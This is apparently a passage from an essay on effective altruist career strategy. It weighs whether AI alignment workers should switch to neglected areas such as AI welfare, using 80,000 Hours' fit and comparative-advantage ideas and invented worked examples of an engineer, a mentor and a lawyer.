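A related worry is that effective altruists' outlook may influence which questions they ask. They tend towards consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an action make it right or wrong, and tend to think in terms of individuals. Raymond D, a forum user who works on several of the neglected problems, argued in a comment in *All of Raymond D's Comments + Replies* that this outlook affects even how MacAskill's list describes them. Some nearby problems look different from other starting points, such as how AI may change the way cultures develop, how it may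 move power from individuals to structures that nobody controls, and what counts as a single AI with an identity of its own. Raymond D would not choose to double the number of people in these fields if all the newcomers leaned consequentialist, even if each was reasonable and sincerely sought the truth.

This is a practical concern because the fields are small. If about 40 people work on AI welfare, another 40 who share an outlook would make up half the field. They would review one another's grant applications and train the next recruits. A reply to Raymond D suggested pairing consequentialists with philosophers from other traditions in research teams, and requiring papers to state the objections that critics from those traditions would raise. A funder could do this cheaply while a field is small.

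MacAskill answered that effective altruists shouldn't be the only people doing this work. Ideally many different groups would do it, but almost nobody was, and he thought it better for effective altruists to do some than for nobody to do any. He compared this with the early days of alignment. He also thought letting the existing movement evolve was more promising than starting a new one.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants effective altruists to stay out of these problems altogether. It doesn't show that they should give up alignment work to take them on, and it gets weaker as companies and universities take up AI welfare. It also suggests that the movement could pay outsiders with different views to work on these problems, which Dai and Raymond D might both welcome.

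### Good compared with whom?

To judge whether she suits a neglected problem, a person needs to decide whom to compare herself with. 80,000 Hours defines personal fit as how productive a person would be in a job in the long run, compared with the average person likely to take it. Relative fit is how good she would be compared with other members of her community.

Suppose a philosopher is better than most academics with university posts in the philosophy of mind, but average among the effective altruists who study it. If the movement needs five philosophers to work on AI welfare and 20 could do it well, it loses little if she does something else. If she can also run a research programme, and few of the other 19 can, she may do more good as a manager.

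80,000 Hours wrote around 2018 that the movement had attracted some of the most promising philosophers of their generation. It said the movement needed more philosophical research, but that the bar for such jobs was very high. It had the impression that software engineering and mathematics skills were also common in the movement, while arts and humanities skills were less common. It had no survey data on this, and the mix of skills may have changed since.

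Few philosophers outside the movement work on these questions. Dai had hoped a significant fraction of philosophers would turn to the problems AI raises as AGI came closer, but says nearly the opposite happened. So the philosopher in the example might do better to apply for an ordinary university post. If she gets it, she displaces someone who would probably never have worked on AI welfare, rather than another effective altruist who would have done that work slightly better.

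80,000 Hours combines these considerations in a formula, which it calls very rough:

long-term impact = (career capital + role impact) × (personal fit + relative fit)

Career capital means the skills, contacts and reputation that will help a person later. Personal fit stays in the formula because someone who is good at her job achieves more that will impress future employers, and is more likely to enjoy the work and keep doing it. It also stays because the rest of the community may not adjust to her choice or fully share her aims. In a field where nearly all the applicants are effective altruists, the two kinds of fit are almost the same, so the formula counts almost the same thing twice.

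She can ask an employer how much she would contribute, how much the next-best candidate would, and what that candidate would do if rejected. 80,000 Hours also suggests asking what annual donation the employer would value as much as her work. She would have to interpret the answers to this carefully, because a rich employer will name a larger sum than a poor one for the same amount of good.

Her relative fit will also change as other people arrive. A comment on *Comparative advantage in the talent market* imagines someone who is 50 percent better than a colleague at operations and 75 percent better at research. He goes into operations because the movement is short of operations staff. Later a newcomer arrives who is better at operations, but by then the first person can't easily return to research. An engineer who moves to AI welfare because it lacks programmers could end up in the same position.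 80,000 Hours expects a growing community to become more like the general population, so it favours skills that are rare in that population.

### Working on a cause one doesn't rank first

*Comparative advantage in the talent market* (2018) argues that people should sometimes work on a cause they don't consider the most important. In its example, Allison has a doctorate in machine learning and a background in policy, but cares most about animal suffering. Bettina is an economist who used to campaign for farm animals and now cares most about AI. If each follows her own priorities, both causes get the less suitable person. If they swap, each woman's preferred cause gets the more suitable person, so both should be pleased, whichever of them is right about what matters.

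The post raises two objections to its own argument. People may lack the motivation to excel at work they think is second best, and they may hold back because they expect nobody else to cooperate. It replies that many effective altruists have changed causes, so their motivation must be fairly flexible, and that the movement could admire people who make such swaps.

One commenter worked on biorisk because of comparative advantage, despite thinking AI was a bigger risk, and found this easy enough because both seemed very important. Staying motivated had been much harder in an earlier public health job. Another commenter thought the problem was worse for researchers than for operations staff or programmers, because researchers may spend their days defending beliefs they don't share.

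A swap is also hard to undo. Someone who gave up meat in return for a friend's donations can start eating it again if the friend stops giving, but Allison can't recover five years of experience if Bettina changes her mind. The problem is worse if one of them has gained skills that are useful anywhere and the other has only learned a specialism she doesn't care about.

A more basic objection is that people with the same values have nothing to trade. If Allison and Bettina agreed about what mattered, each would take the job in which she did more good, allowing for how many people already did it. The argument for swapping therefore applies to an alignment researcher only if she disagrees with someone in AI welfare about priorities and that person will switch to alignment in return. If she thinks alignment is far more important and nobody will take her place, her talent for AI welfare is not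 enough reason to switch.

The post suggests that a donor could replace the second person by funding the cause that someone leaves. This would work poorly when someone leaves a team such as METR, which says it could raise far more money than it can find people to spend it on. It might work better if a machine learning researcher left AI welfare for alignment, since a donor could fund a grant in AI welfare, which has few salaries to offer.

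### An engineer, a mentor and a lawyer

These three people and the amounts of work they do are invented. Each has five years of useful work left before AI changes the field beyond recognition. A unit of AI welfare work is worth 3 units of alignment work under logarithmic returns, as above, and about 0.8 under square-root returns.

The first is a junior engineer in alignment. Like the junior researcher in an earlier example, she does 5 units of work a year, and alignment loses only 1 unit a year if she leaves. If she moves to AI welfare, she spends a year learning the subject and then does 4 units a year with a supervisor or half a unit without one.

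The mentor and her three juniors come from the same example, so if she leaves, alignment loses 25 units a year if nobody replaces her and 8 if somebody does. She needs a year to learn about AI welfare. After that she does 8 units a year by herself, or 20 if someone pays for three juniors who would otherwise have done nothing useful.

The lawyer drafts legislation. An AI safety group wants to hire her. She would do 6 units a year there, and the group's second choice would do 5. She could instead advise legislators on bills about the legal status of AI systems, where she would do 7 units a year. She already has the skills and would start at once.

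The table gives five-year totals in units of alignment work or, for the lawyer, AI safety policy work of the same value.

| | Loss to AI safety | Gain to AI welfare, logarithmic returns | Gain to AI welfare, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, with a supervisor | 5 | 48 | 12 |
| Engineer, without a supervisor | 5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Mentor alone, replaced | 40 | 96 | 25 |
| Mentor alone, not replaced | 125 | 96 | 25 |
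| Mentor with three juniors, replaced | 40 | 240 | 62 |
| Mentor with three juniors, not replaced | 125 | 240 | 62 |
| Lawyer | 5 | 105 | 27 |

The engineer should move if somebody will supervise her. If nobody will, she would do hardly any more good by moving than by staying under logarithmic returns, and less under square-root returns. So she should compare particular job offers rather than fields.

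The mentor's choice is much harder. In the earlier version of her case, she should have moved under logarithmic returns even if nobody replaced her. With real headcounts and a year of retraining, she should stay unless she has a replacement or a team to lead in AI welfare. Under square-root returns, she should move only if she has both. She could also stay and replace one of her three juniors with someone who works on AI welfare. Alignment would lose 5 units a year and AI welfare would gain 4, which is worth 12 under logarithmic returns and 3 under square-root returns. If that went badly, she could reverse it the next year.

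The lawyer has the clearest case for choosing the neglected problem, because AI safety employers can easily hire someone else and she needs no retraining. But she needs a paid job, and few employers in AI welfare advertise for lawyers. She also assumes the work wouldn't happen without her. If a donor could hire a lawyer from outside the movement who would do 5 of her 7 units, she would add only 2 units a year. Over five years, those additional units would be worth 30 under logarithmic returns and 8 under square-root returns, so the advantage of choosing AI welfare over the AI safety job would be much smaller.

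If AGI is close, retraining takes up a larger share of a person's remaining useful years. A year of retraining takes a fifth of that time for someone with five years left and a third for someone with three. This affects the engineer and the mentor but not the lawyer.

### Trying the work before moving

Suppose the engineer thinks she is equally likely to do 4 units a year in AI welfare or half a unit, and returns follow the square root. If she moves straight away, her expected gain is about 7 units and alignment loses 5, for a net gain of 2. If she first spends a month on a trial project to find out which figure is right, and moves only if it is 4, the net gain averages 3.7. Alignment loses at most 0.4 units from the trial, so the trial is clearly worth doing. Alignment could lose 2 units from a month of the mentor's time, so the mentor has more reason to try the work at weekends or through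 a student.

There are already some ways to try working on a neglected problem. *Open Thread 422*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, advertised a one-week fellowship on digital minds in Cambridge that August, with a stipend of £1,000. In March 2025, Bradford Saad mentioned in a discussion under *Gideon Futerman's Quick takes* that the Future Impact Group was taking applications for projects on the same subject. A week is long enough to meet people and find out which questions they work on, but probably too short to show whether someone can make progress on those questions. A small research project with a deadline and an outside reader would be a better test.

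She can also wait until the neglected fields are ready for her, as MacAskill expects most people to do. The reader who doubted their readiness thought it reasonable to reconsider in three or four years. If the engineer spends those years in alignment, she can use her experience of testing models in AI welfare research too. Someone who spends them on theories of consciousness would find it harder to move into alignment. But the fields won't become ready unless a few people found the organisations and supervise the first recruits, and the mentor with an offer to lead a team is better suited to that than the engineer.

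Switching too readily also has drawbacks. Aaron Scher asked whether making it very easy to switch could do harm, because people would follow each new enthusiasm. For example, a group might start working on AI evaluations because a prominent person is excited about them, then move to governance when that becomes popular. MacAskill values people who change their minds quickly, but a field with 40 people also needs some who stay long enough to become experts.

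Scher suggested that funders could support people for three years and tell them they may switch to something more useful during that time. A funder of AI welfare could offer those terms to an alignment researcher. She would have time to learn the subject properly, and could return to alignment before the grant ended.
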